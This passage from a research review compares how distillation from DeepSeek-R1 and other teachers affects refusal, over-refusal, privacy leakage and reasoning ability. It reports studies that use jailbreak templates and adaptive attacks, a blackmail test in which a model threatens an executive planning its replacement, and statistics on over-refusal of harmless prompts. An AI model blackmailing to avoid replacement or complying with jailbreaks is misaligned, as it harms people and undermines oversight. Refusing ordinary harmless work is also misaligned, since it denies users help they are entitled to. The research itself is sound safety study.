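On average, the students refused 1.29 percentage points less often than the assistants and responded responsibly 4.93 points less often. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 463 questions, so the gap in refusals is about six questions per model. Harmful answers became rarer overall, but rose from none to about 1% in the two larger Qwen students.

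Zhang and colleagues conclude that distillation generally damages safety, but five of their six comparisons use a baseline assistant that DeepSeek didn't start from. In the sixth, which compares the student with its starting model, the student improved on all three measures, and each score moved closer to R1's. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Llama models had learned from little Chinese text, and that DeepSeek's Chinese examples helped them recognise risky questions.

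Discrimination was an exception. Every student refused fewer questions about it than the assistant it was compared with. The 70B student refused 19.8%, down from 25.9% for its comparison assistant, even though R1 refused 32.0%.

### Privacy, stereotypes and harmless questions

In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested more than how models respond to harmful requests. They compared four of DeepSeek's distilled models, the largest with 14 billion weights, to ordinary assistants. They also tested the s1.1 models, which were trained on about 1,000 R1 traces, but classified them under "supervised fine-tuning" instead of "distillation".

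| Measure | Ordinary assistants | DeepSeek's students | s1.1 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data leaked, no examples in prompt | 86.30% | 81.47% | 96.65% |
| Leaked after examples of leaking | 96.53% | 49.70% | 88.17% |
| Leaked after examples of refusing | 22.36% | 5.12% | 82.72% |
| Stereotyped responses | 4.91% | 10.50% | 4.46% |
| Harmless ethics questions refused | 0.52% | 32.00% | 82.73% |

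In the privacy test, the prompt contained personal details such as email addresses, and the model had to decide whether to repeat one. The distilled DeepSeek models protected the data better than the assistants, but mainly when the prompt included worked examples. They did worse than the assistants on stereotypes and refused about a third of the ethics questions, which asked whether an everyday action was wrong. Some of the responses counted as refusals may be failures to give a usable verdict, which are common in small reasoning models.

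The students' safety score on harmful requests was about 20%, compared with 80% for the assistants. The students refused more harmless questions than the assistants but fewer harmful ones, so a general change in the tendency to refuse can't explain the difference. All four students started from models without assistant training, so the gap between 80% and 20% doesn't measure how much safety they lost.

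Kini and colleagues suggest that distillation can pass on or amplify a teacher's biases, but they didn't test R1. The s1.1 models, which learned from R1, gave stereotyped responses to ordinary prompts no more often than the assistants did, though their thousand training traces may have been too few to pass on a bias. The two groups of R1 students share a teacher, so the large differences between them must come from something else, such as the amount of data, its subject matter or the starting models.

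### Refusals that depend on the first sentence

An ordinary assistant usually commits to refusing or complying in the first words of its answer. A reasoning model could weigh the request first, and Yamaguchi and colleagues examined whether it does. They gave four reasoning models 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts. Each model wrote five reasoning traces per prompt and five answers per trace. An automatic scorer rated every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

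Write $\sigma(x)$ for the standard deviation of all the scores for prompt $x$, and $\sigma(x,z)$ for the standard deviation among answers that follow the same trace $z$. If half the traces always lead to refusal and the other half always to full compliance, then

$$\sigma(x) = 0.5, \qquad \sigma(x,z) = 0.$$

In all four models, fixing the trace substantially reduced the variation. The models had therefore not settled every refusal before they began to reason.

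The researchers took 32 prompts for which the outcome depended almost entirely on the trace. To find where in the trace the outcome was determined, they cut the traces after successive sentences and had the model continue ten times from each cut. The first sentence often determined the outcome in DeepSeek's Llama-8B student, but the outcome was determined more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that learned to reason about safety policies in its traces.

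For one harmful request, the Llama-8B student's average score over 15 continuations was 0.00 after one opening sentence and 0.98 after another with nearly the same meaning. With the same two openings, DeepSeek's Qwen-7B student averaged 0.13 and 1.00. A third opening had a less consistent effect across the two models, with averages of 0.18 for Llama-8B and 0.58 for Qwen-7B.

Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both students inherited these associations from R1. This is plausible because both trained on the same samples, but the study has no control for it. A reasoning model with a different teacher might respond similarly to the same openings, because some sentences lead more naturally to an explanation and others to an objection. The 32 prompts are also deliberately unusual, since many other prompts always produce the same outcome.

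The sampling results in *SafeChain* give a rough idea of how often chance matters. Jiang and colleagues drew five responses to each of 60 StrongReject prompts. The 70B student's responses were safe 60% of the time on average, but all five were safe for only 33% of the prompts. If the prompt alone fixed the outcome, that share would be 60%. If every response had an independent 60% chance of being safe, it would be

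$$0.6^5 \approx 8\%.$$

The observed share lies between the two, so the student consistently responds safely to some requests but varies between attempts on others.

Zhou and colleagues also noticed that R1 and the 70B student refused a request when they considered its safety in the trace and judged it unsafe, but answered when they didn't consider safety there. DeepSeek documented no safety training that would have taught the students to consider safety consistently. Jiang and colleagues found that R1 and its students gave safer responses when they had to skip the trace. Part of that gain may be automatic, since an empty trace can't contain anything unsafe, but the result suggests that the students can refuse some requests that they fulfil when they reason first.

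### Why the students refuse less

A student model could comply with harmful requests more often because its teacher is permissive, because its training data contains no refusals, or as a side effect of fine-tuning. The available comparisons can partly separate these causes.

#### The teacher's own refusals

The distilled models were trained on traces generated before R1's safety rewards were introduced, so the finished R1 is a poor proxy for their teacher. DeepSeek used those rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final training stage. DeepSeek-V3, which generated many of the students' other training samples, was less safe than R1 on AirBench but much safer on the code interpreter test. Determining whether the students copied their teacher's refusal rate would require testing the unreleased checkpoint that generated the traces.

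A student can comply with many harmful requests even if its teacher rarely does. In *SafeChain*, QwQ-32B-Preview gave safe responses to 97.1% of the StrongReject prompts, while Sky-T1, which learned from QwQ's traces, gave safe responses to only 51.4%. Both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so gaining reasoning ability didn't in itself require a loss of safety. However, Sky-T1 had further training after it learned from QwQ, so the traces may not account for the whole gap.

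#### Training data without refusals

The filter that would have removed most abstentions from DeepSeek's reasoning samples would also have removed most refusals. This may be enough to explain how the five students that started without assistant training handle harmful requests, because nothing else in their documented training clearly taught them to refuse.

The 70B student could refuse harmful requests before distillation, and a lack of refusal examples wouldn't by itself remove that ability, so the training on harmless problems must have changed something. Zhou and colleagues suspect that it eroded Llama's earlier safety training, as other harmless fine-tuning can.

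#### Harmless fine-tuning with and without a teacher

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) provide a useful control in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. They trained small assistants from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on Dolly, a public set of harmless instructions with human-written answers. In one version, the small assistant learned only from those answers. In the other, it learned from the same answers, but half of the loss came from matching the token probabilities of a larger assistant from the same family.

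They formatted the training data in two ways. The chat format includes the special markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's, while the plain format leaves them out. Every test used the chat format, as in ordinary use. The table gives harmful compliance rates in percent, so higher figures are worse.

| Student and test | Before training | Plain, no teacher | Chat, no teacher | Plain, with teacher | Chat, with teacher |
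|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 12.2 | 22.5 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.1 | 28.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, HarmBench | 11.6 | 20.4 | 13.3 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 28.7 | 53.2 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 31.9 | 17.8 | 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 35.2 | 41.7 | 34.9 | 41.0 |

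With the chat format, Gemma's compliance on SORRY-Bench rose by 35 points when it was fine-tuned with a teacher and by 37 points when it was fine-tuned on human answers without one. Qwen shows the same pattern on both SORRY-Bench and HarmBench. The teacher can't be the cause in these cases, since compliance rose about as much without it. On HarmBench, however, adding the teacher raised Llama's compliance by a further 17 points in either format.

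Training in the plain format usually preserved more refusals, possibly because a model trained on plain text changes less when the chat markers are present. Similarly, students in the two-mode experiment on maths ability kept their old behaviour in one context and lost it in another. Models trained in the plain format also learned less of the intended task, as their answers to ordinary instructions improved less.

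Budathoki and colleagues then gave the teacher and the student different formats. Gemma's compliance on SORRY-Bench was 18.3% when only the student used the chat format, 16.9% when only the teacher did, and 51.4% when both did. They concluded that the student's format was the main cause of the damage, but these figures suggest that the combination was. The students may have learned less from the data when their format differed from the teacher's.

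#### Teachers with weakened refusal

If a teacher's lack of refusal affects its students, students of a weakened teacher should comply with harmful requests more often than students of an intact one, even if both learn only from harmless questions. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They weakened each model's refusal to five different degrees, collected its answers to up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and trained fresh copies of the original model on each set of answers. A control student learned from the intact model's answers to the same prompts.

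All the models then received 100 harmful requests, and GPT-4.1 judged their responses. The table gives the compliance rates for all but the weakest degree, which barely changed the teachers.

| Teacher's refusal | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact (control) | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Slightly weakened | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| Moderately weakened | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
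| Strongly weakened | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| Most weakened | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

The researchers express the effect as a transfer ratio. With $r$ for the compliance rate, it is

$$\tau = \frac{r(\text{student of weakened teacher}) - r(\text{control student})}{r(\text{weakened teacher}) - r(\text{intact teacher})}.$$

For the most weakened Qwen teacher this gives $(60-6)/(92-4) = 0.61$, so the student changed about 61% as much as its teacher. For Llama-2 the ratio is 0.32. Qwen's students changed along with their teacher, while Llama-2's students stayed safe until their teacher complied with nearly everything.

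The controls make this strong evidence that something about the teacher reached the student. The 95% confidence interval for the last Qwen student runs from 49.7% to 69.4%, far above the control's 2.8% to 12.5%. It is less certain that the transfer was hidden, as the term "subliminal learning" implies, because a weakened teacher may visibly give fewer warnings when it answers harmless questions. The experiment also lacks a comparison teacher altered to the same extent in a way unrelated to refusal. That comparison matters most for Llama-2, because 19% of the most weakened teacher's outputs in the safety test were degenerate text.

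The control students were also fine-tuned on harmless data but lost very little refusal. Their training text came from an identical model, whereas Dolly's answers were written by people and reduced refusal much more in the chat format. The comparison is only suggestive because the tests and training settings differ, but it fits the evidence from maths and science that training on unfamiliar text changes a model more than training on its own text. R1's long traces were very unlike anything Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct would have written, so side effects of fine-tuning probably account for part of its loss of refusal.

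The weakened-teacher result applies less directly to DeepSeek's students because König and colleagues used the same model as teacher and student. Hidden transfer appears mainly between models that share a starting point, which R1 and its students don't. If R1's earlier checkpoint passed on permissiveness, it probably did so through the visible content of the traces.

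## Teaching refusal with a stronger model's answers

A student can become less likely to refuse harmful requests even when its training data contains nothing about safety, so developers might try adding a stronger model's refusals to the data. Several groups have done this. Some of their students complied with harmful requests more often than before, and some became safer but worse at maths or too quick to refuse.

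### Three students of o1-mini

Models that refuse a harmful request in English often comply when it is translated into another language. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in three small student models. The teacher was o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that complied with only 3.1% of the prompts in MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in ten languages. They collected o1-mini's answers to about 28,000 prompts from another multilingual set, XSafety, and fine-tuned the students on all of them with LoRA. GPT-4o judged the students' answers to MultiJail. The table also shows a second version of each student, trained only on o1-mini's plain refusals. All figures are percentages.

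| Student | Harmful compliance before | All answers | Plain refusals only | GSM8K before | All answers | Plain refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 | 70.4 | 62.6 | 61.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 | 92.1 | 87.5 | 87.7 |

When the students were trained on all the answers, harmful compliance rose in every one, by up to 16.6 points. The increases recurred for Gemma and Qwen when the researchers repeated the training, but not for Llama. Llama's harmful compliance averaged 12.4% across its four runs (the paper prints 12.7%), about the same as before training. It gave fewer safe answers in three of those runs because more of its replies were irrelevant or unintelligible.

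Harmful compliance also rose in larger students, from 3.2% to 11.6% in Llama-2-13B and from 4.8% to 11.6% in Gemma-3-12B, though by less than a percentage point in Qwen3-14B. Training all of Gemma-2-2B's weights led to 19.8% harmful compliance, close to the result with LoRA.

The students can't simply have copied o1-mini's rate of compliance with harmful requests, since they all started above it and a closer match would have made them safer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that distillation amplified the teacher's few lapses, but they had no control student with a different teacher. Some of Qwen's increase in harmful replies may reflect better comprehension, because the test counts an unusable reply as not harmful, so a model can look safe in a language it barely understands. In Swahili and Javanese, which were absent from the training data, Qwen gave fewer unusable replies and more harmful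 ones after training.

#### Refusals that discuss the subject

Many of o1-mini's answers engaged with a sensitive subject without quite becoming harmful. When asked about the merits of Hitler's ideas, for instance, it condemned him but also discussed roads and employment. Zhang and colleagues call such answers "boundary" refusals. Gemma-3-12B, acting as a judge, classified 33.1% of the answers as boundary refusals, 57.2% as plain refusals and 9.7% as neither.

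Training on the plain refusals alone reduced harmful compliance by 6.67 points in Llama and 1.71 points in Qwen, compared with the untrained students. In Gemma, harmful compliance still rose by 6.98 points, less than half the earlier increase.

Boundary answers could have a large effect because they are long. If they averaged five times the length of a plain refusal, they would supply about three-quarters of the tokens in the two groups. A student that learns to discuss dangerous subjects carefully may later discuss them without the care. After training on all the answers, Llama responded to a Korean question about a biological attack with safety precautions for the attacker, where o1-mini had simply declined.

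However, the second training set also left out the 9.7% of answers that fitted neither group, which is where the judge was told to put any answer that complied with a harmful request. Removing some openly harmful examples may explain part of the improvement. Training a student without that 9.7% but with the boundary answers would have separated the two effects.

The cleaner refusals did little to help the students' maths scores. All three students lost between 4 and 9 points on GSM8K with either training set. Learning another model's style can weaken a student's reasoning, and so can two passes over data made up almost entirely of refusals. This experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

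### Safe answers from DeepSeek-R1

A reasoning model can produce a long, hesitant trace before it refuses, and a student learns from that trace as well as from the refusal. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, combined 200 harmful questions with 20 templates designed to get past refusals and gave the resulting prompts to R1. They kept a response only if a classifier rated both its trace and its answer safe. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-14B and three of the students DeepSeek had distilled from R1 on 1,000 of these responses and 100 answers to harmless questions.

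Each model was tested on 50 other harmful questions in three forms: as written, rephrased to be persuasive, and rewritten repeatedly by an attacking model that adapted to the replies. On the questions as written, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's harmful compliance fell from 60% to 20%. Against the adaptive attack, it fell only from 66% to 54%.

Five risky patterns in R1's traces help explain why:

- Lack of safety awareness: the trace never recognises that the request is harmful.
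- Strong vacillation: it recognises the harm but considers fulfilling the request anyway.
- Weak vacillation: it rejects the harmful request but wonders whether to go along with something around it, such as a role the prompt asks it to play.
- Harmful additions: it supplies dangerous details while explaining the problem.
- Inconsistency: the trace decides to refuse, and the final answer complies.

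The classifier reduced most of these patterns, but the share of traces with weak vacillation rose from 33% to 66%. That share can double without any new cases if a filter discards half the traces but keeps all those with weak vacillation.

To see which patterns mattered, Zhang and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on sets of 250 traces. Removing every pattern except weak vacillation did not improve on the classifier's selection. Also removing weak vacillation lowered harmful compliance from 45% to 21%. Traces that waver over the role-play are harmless by themselves, but they seem to teach the student to accept part of a manipulative prompt.

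#### Changing the teacher's instructions

Removing every risky trace would have left only 6.6% of the data, so the researchers changed how they generated it. For one version, they instructed R1 to look for risks and refuse clearly. For a stricter version, they also instructed it to refuse immediately, without considering other ways to fulfil the request, and to open its answer with "Sorry". They also had GPT-4o write short traces, and made a version with a fixed refusal and an empty trace. The table gives harmful compliance in percent, averaged over the three forms of question.

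| Training data | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 |
| R1, default prompt | 38.0 | 36.0 | 58.0 | 31.3 |
| R1, told to look for risks | 14.7 | 10.7 | 13.3 | 7.3 |
| R1, stricter instruction | 6.7 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o, short traces | 7.3 | 6.0 | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| Fixed refusal, no trace | 63.3 | 34.7 | 1.3 | 26.7 |

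So the same teacher could be a poor or a good source of refusals, depending on its instructions. Replacing R1 with Gemini 2.5 Pro made less difference. For the 7B student, Gemini gave 30.0% with the default prompt and 14.7% with the stricter instruction.

Short reasoning worked about as well as long reasoning, but removing it entirely was risky. The fixed refusal didn't help the 7B student at all, and the 32B student's score on MATH500 fell from 92.2% to 52.2%. Qwen3-14B became very safe, but its score on a programming test fell from 63.9% to 25.9%. Mixing empty traces for harmful prompts with full traces for harmless ones may have disrupted these models' usual reasoning.

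Zhang and colleagues report that the stricter instruction left reasoning performance largely unchanged. That holds for the 7B and 32B students, but R1-Distill-Llama-8B's average over three maths and programming tests fell from 47.2% to 41.9%.

### Refusals written by the student

A student that writes its own refusals doesn't have to adopt another model's style. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) told each student that a prompt was harmful and that it should refuse. The student then wrote a trace and a refusal, and the researchers used the classifier Llama Guard 3 to filter out anything unsafe. They removed the added instruction before training, so that the student learned to refuse the prompt without it. The training data also included the student's ordinary answers to harmless prompts.

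They compared this method, ThinkSafe, with training on two existing datasets. SafeChain, which Jiang and colleagues published, contains R1's answers to the same pool of prompts. STAR-1 contains 1,000 selected traces that a larger model wrote with reference to safety policies. In each cell below, the first number is the average rate of harmful responses on HarmBench, StrongReject and WildJailbreak, and the second is the average accuracy on four reasoning tests.

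| Student | Before | SafeChain | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 62.6 / 45.0 | 60.4 / 39.9 | 48.4 / 41.7 | 37.4 / 44.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.8 / 74.5 | 41.5 / 73.9 | 24.9 / 74.6 | 5.8 / 77.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0 / 76.1 | 38.9 / 78.7 | 18.3 / 78.6 | 5.6 / 78.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 57.9 / 69.2 | 50.5 / 69.3 | 49.9 / 68.2 | 39.2 / 69.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 52.0 / 67.7 | 44.4 / 64.1 | 14.1 / 64.5 | 24.9 / 67.6 |

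ThinkSafe usually produced the safest student, with little loss of reasoning ability. The exception was R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which was safer with STAR-1 than with ThinkSafe. However, with STAR-1 it lost 3 points in reasoning and refused 12.0% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.6% after ThinkSafe.

Training on R1's supposedly safe answers made the two larger Qwen models in the table less safe. On StrongReject, the rate of harmful responses rose from 4.5% to 39.0% for Qwen3-8B and from 5.1% to 46.7% for Qwen3-32B.

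Llama Guard 3 both selected ThinkSafe's training data and judged whether responses in the tests were harmful, which could have made the method look more effective than it was. But selecting the data with another classifier, WildGuard, gave nearly the same results.

#### How much the student's own wording matters

SafeChain and ThinkSafe differ in both the instruction and who wrote the answers. To isolate the effect of who wrote the answers, Lee and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B the same instruction to refuse, then trained each on the other's data. Qwen3-1.7B's average reasoning score fell by 22.6 points, compared with 0.5 points when it was trained on its own data.

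Lee and colleagues' overall safety score averages the three harmful-response rates with the rate of refusing harmless prompts. The R1 student's score improved by 14.3 points with Qwen's data but by only 8.0 with its own. Training on its own wording did protect the student's reasoning, and De la Fuente and Conmy saw a similar trade-off between safety and reasoning with text written by GPT-4.1.

Lee and colleagues also explain mathematically why a student's own answers change it less. Let $p$ be the student's original distribution over answers to a prompt, $\alpha$ the share of those answers that the classifier accepts, and $p^{+}$ the distribution of the accepted ones. For any training distribution $r$ made up only of accepted answers,

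$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p) = -\log\alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p^{+}).$$

The first term is the part of the distance that unavoidably comes from dropping the unsafe answers. The second is zero if the remaining answers keep their original proportions, and positive if a teacher's preferences replace those proportions. Telling the student to refuse also shifts the proportions, so the second term isn't zero for ThinkSafe on harmful prompts. A small distance doesn't guarantee a good result, because a student that changes little may not become much safer.

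In a test without the added instruction, the researchers sampled five answers per prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. A prompt that the student answers safely half the time has a 3% chance ($0.5^5$) of being kept, while one that it answers safely 95% of the time has a 77% chance. The data therefore consisted mostly of prompts that needed no correction, and Qwen3-8B's safety score got slightly worse, from 19.6 to 21.3 (lower is better). With the instruction, the score improved to 4.5.

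### A safer teacher can produce a less safe student

If refusal passed directly from teacher to student, the safest teacher should be the best choice. In April 2026, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested this with seven teachers and six students. Each teacher saw written safety policies while it composed a trace and an answer. The researchers filtered out harmful answers and trained the students without the policies in the prompt. Here are the results for two of the students, in percent:

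| Teacher | Llama-3.2-1B, harmful compliance on WildJailbreak | Qwen2.5-14B, harmful compliance on WildJailbreak | Qwen2.5-14B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7 | 35.4 | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 20.0 | 22.2 | 44.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.4 | 17.8 | 68.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 11.0 | 9.8 | 77.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 44.1 | 15.4 | 84.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 25.6 | 21.0 | 87.1 |
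| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 47.3 | 19.3 | 84.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 20.4 | 54.2 | 67.8 |

Larger teachers generally gave fewer harmful answers to the training prompts, but the 70B teacher left Llama-3.2-1B far less safe than the 8B teacher did. It also left the student less safe than no distillation. Model family doesn't explain the difference, because both teachers are Llama models. The problem isn't limited to one teacher either, since the 70B model made Qwen2.5-14B safer, while QwQ-32B made that student much less safe. A weak teacher had a clearer effect on ability. Qwen2.5-14B scored only 44.2% on GSM8K after learning from the 1.5B model, about half its score with the 32B teacher.

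Pathmanathan and Huang trace many of the remaining unsafe answers to the student as it was before distillation. When a student's first answer was unsafe, other samples for the same prompt were often safe. The unsafe answers also produced internal activity closer to the original student's. Picking the answer whose activity was least similar to the original student's, out of eight, lowered harmful compliance by about 28 to 35% of its previous level on three tests, but lowered accuracy by 7.6% on GSM8K and 11.4% on MMLU.

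This similarity suggests that the students keep some of their old habits after learning to refuse, but it doesn't prove where an unsafe answer came from. Training had taught the students to refuse, so their refusals would look less like the original model's answers than their compliant answers do.

### Limiting what the student learns

In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) used on-policy distillation to teach a model refusal without an outside teacher. They compared the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts to find a vector associated with refusal. They then added that vector to a copy of the model, which made the copy refuse nearly everything, and used the copy as the teacher.

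The student trained on its own answers to 100 harmful prompts. The loss was the reverse KL divergence between student and teacher, summed over 50 tokens linked to refusal instead of the whole vocabulary. The student therefore didn't have to copy everything about the teacher, which also refuses harmless questions.

| Student | Harmful compliance before | After | General ability before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
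| Qwen3-4B | 2.87% | 0.91% | 71.68 | 71.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59% | 1.48% | 68.90 | 69.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26% | 4.06% | 63.61 | 62.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.75% | 3.54% | 63.64 | 63.18 |

The method worked well for the Qwen models but changed Llama-3-8B very little. Correcting all tokens instead of 50 lowered the Llama models' scores on maths and programming by another 2 to 4 points, and the Qwen models' scores by less than one.

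The results were sensitive to the choice of tokens. When Li and colleagues chose them from one-token replies, they got openings such as "Sorry". Using seven-token replies added words that give a reason, such as "illegal" and "harmful". In another version, they chose the tokens from the ordinary Llama-3-8B's replies instead of the steered copy's. Most of these tokens were paragraph breaks, and after training, harmful compliance on one test rose from 1% to 75%.

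### Harmless examples and over-refusal

A student that refuses everything would pass most of these tests. Without the 100 harmless examples in the R1 experiment, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B complied with 1.3% to 2.0% of harmful prompts, but refused up to 54.7% of harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones. With those examples, it complied with 4.0% to 7.3% of the harmful prompts and refused at most 12.0% of the harmless ones. The harmless training and test prompts both came from XSTest, so the benefit may be smaller on other prompts. SafeSteer used no harmless examples. Its main benchmarks show that the students could still do ordinary tasks, but don't test how they handled harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

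In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) applied ThinkSafe's approach to political persuasion. They wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for manipulation and still answer factual questions about politics. After one attempt, 19.88% of the harmful prompts had no acceptable refusal. Dropping these prompts would have removed what may be the hardest cases, so they retried with stronger instructions until only 0.20% of the harmful prompts lacked an acceptable refusal.

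Training only on these refusals lowered the average rate of unsafe responses on three general safety tests from 26.26% to 0.14%, but raised over-refusal on XSTest from 2% to 74%. The refusals were in the student's own words, so using the student's wording is not enough to prevent over-refusal.

Adding harmless answers helped, and the student's own answers helped more than R1's. In a separate comparison, replacing SafeChain's answers with ones written by Qwen3-8B reduced over-refusal from 15.2% to 5.2% but modestly increased harmful responses. The two sets weren't perfectly matched, so the source of the answers may not explain the whole difference.

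López-Ávila and colleagues also wrote pairs of similar prompts, one to refuse and one to answer. Training on such pairs cut refusals of the harmless prompts in new pairs from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals of the harmful prompts fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%. Like many of o1-mini's answers, these examples lie near the boundary between refusing and answering, but each one clearly does one or the other.

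Clear refusals have the strongest evidence for making students safer, because changing only R1's instructions produced large improvements in four models. Using the student's own wording mainly preserves its other abilities, and including harmless examples keeps it from refusing too much. These methods work less well when the student has little ability to refuse before training. After training on its own refusals, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B still gave harmful responses to 56% of requests, down from 67%.

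## Gemini traits that survive filtering of the training data

Developers can teach a student to refuse by adding clear refusals to its training data, but *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Google DeepMind, 2026) found that deleting the examples that show an unwanted behaviour is often a poor way to remove it. In experiments on Gemini 3 Flash, deleting the few hundred prompts most closely linked to an odd trait had almost no effect, but having a different teacher answer those prompts removed the trait.

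*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, the researchers' earlier Google DeepMind paper, gave them a reason to look for the source of such traits in SFT. It compared the finished Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro with versions that had received only Gemini's SFT after pretraining. The scores were very similar on tests that included refusing harmless requests, answering harmful ones and cheating on a programming task, so later stages such as RL had apparently changed little. DeepMind doesn't claim that this holds for other companies' models, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the behaviour was already there after pretraining.

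### Distress, date disbelief and blackmail

DeepMind chose three traits that Gemini 3 Flash shows after SFT and the comparison model, Olmo 3, does not.

One such trait is language that sounds like distress. *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) tests for it by giving a model a task, often an impossible number puzzle, and then rejecting every answer. A second model rates each reply from 0 (calm) to 10 (complete breakdown). Over eight turns, more than 70% of the conversations with Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open-weight models, contained strong negative emotion, meaning a score of 5 or more. The figure was below 1% for models from other companies. Gemini 2.5 Flash apologised for its "persistent and frankly astounding inability to solve this puzzle". The score measures the wording of a reply and can't show whether a model feels anything.

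Another such trait is disbelief about the date. Some doubt is reasonable, because a model's pretraining data always ends before people start to use it, but Gemini doubts the date more than is reasonable. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* describes an early test in which Gemini 3, without internet access, accused the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy of trying to trick it about the date. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* quotes reasoning in which the model assumes that a user who asks for current news wants a forecast written as if it were news. DeepMind measured date disbelief by asking for summaries of 800 documents dated 2026 and counting how often the model doubted, in its trace or its answer, that the year was 2026. The trait may not be unique to Google's models. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post tested two Gemma models and Qwen3.5-27B, and found date disbelief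 not much more common in the Gemma models than in Qwen.

The last trait is blackmail, which DeepMind measured with a modified version of an Anthropic test. The model handles a company's email, which reveals that an executive plans to replace the model and is having an affair. The score is the share of runs in which the model uses the affair as a threat. DeepMind calls the scenario highly contrived, so the score is better suited to tracking behaviour that can pass between models than to predicting what Gemini does in ordinary use.

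### Keeping the prompts and changing the teacher

DeepMind calls its method post-training diffing. It starts from two training pipelines, one that produces a trait and one that doesn't, and exchanges their parts until the trait appears or disappears. The second pipeline here was that of Olmo 3, whose training data is public. The main experiment had four steps:

1. Draw 10,000 prompts at random from Olmo 3's SFT data.
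2. Collect several sets of answers to them. One set was Olmo's original training data, which DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B had written. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, wrote the others.
3. Train a fresh copy of the Gemini 3 Flash base model on each set.
4. Measure the three traits in every student.

The students share a starting model and a list of prompts, so any difference between them must come from the answers. Few comparisons using DeepSeek's released students were this well controlled.

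| Base model | Prompts | Answers | Date disbelief and blackmail | Distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini's | Gemini's SFT data | Present | High |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Olmo's | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Present | Lower |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Olmo's | R1 and QwQ-32B | Largely gone | Lower, by about as much |
| Olmo 3 | Olmo's | R1 and QwQ-32B | Absent | Lower still |

The second and third rows differ only in who wrote the answers, and that determined whether the student doubted the date or resorted to blackmail. The students of Kimi and GLM fitted the pattern too. Across the three named teachers, students tended to score higher when their teachers did, but they doubted the date less often than their teachers and blackmailed more often.

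Olmo 3's own clean record on blackmail means little, because it seldom notices the opportunity. The rate can be split into two parts:

$$P(\text{blackmail}) = P(\text{notices the opportunity}) \times P(\text{blackmail} \mid \text{notices}).$$

Olmo 3 almost never noticed the opportunity, so the Gemini student trained on Olmo's data is more informative. That student noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other students, but when it did, it was the least likely to go through with the threat. The answers had therefore changed what the student was inclined to do, not just what it could work out.

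Distress, by contrast, fell when the prompts changed from Gemini's to Olmo's, whichever model answered them. DeepMind didn't pursue this but offers two possible explanations. Gemini's own SFT prompts may include situations that draw out frustrated answers. Or one of the prompt sets may contain too little about how to respond to repeated rejection, so the student falls back on habits from pretraining.

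### Swapping answers and deleting prompts

DeepMind then tried to find out which of the 10,000 answers mattered. Researchers who trace a behaviour to its training data usually estimate what would happen without a few examples. This works when a few examples are responsible, but if any large enough part of the data would produce the behaviour, removing a few changes nothing. DeepMind therefore swapped Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers with those in the original Olmo data.

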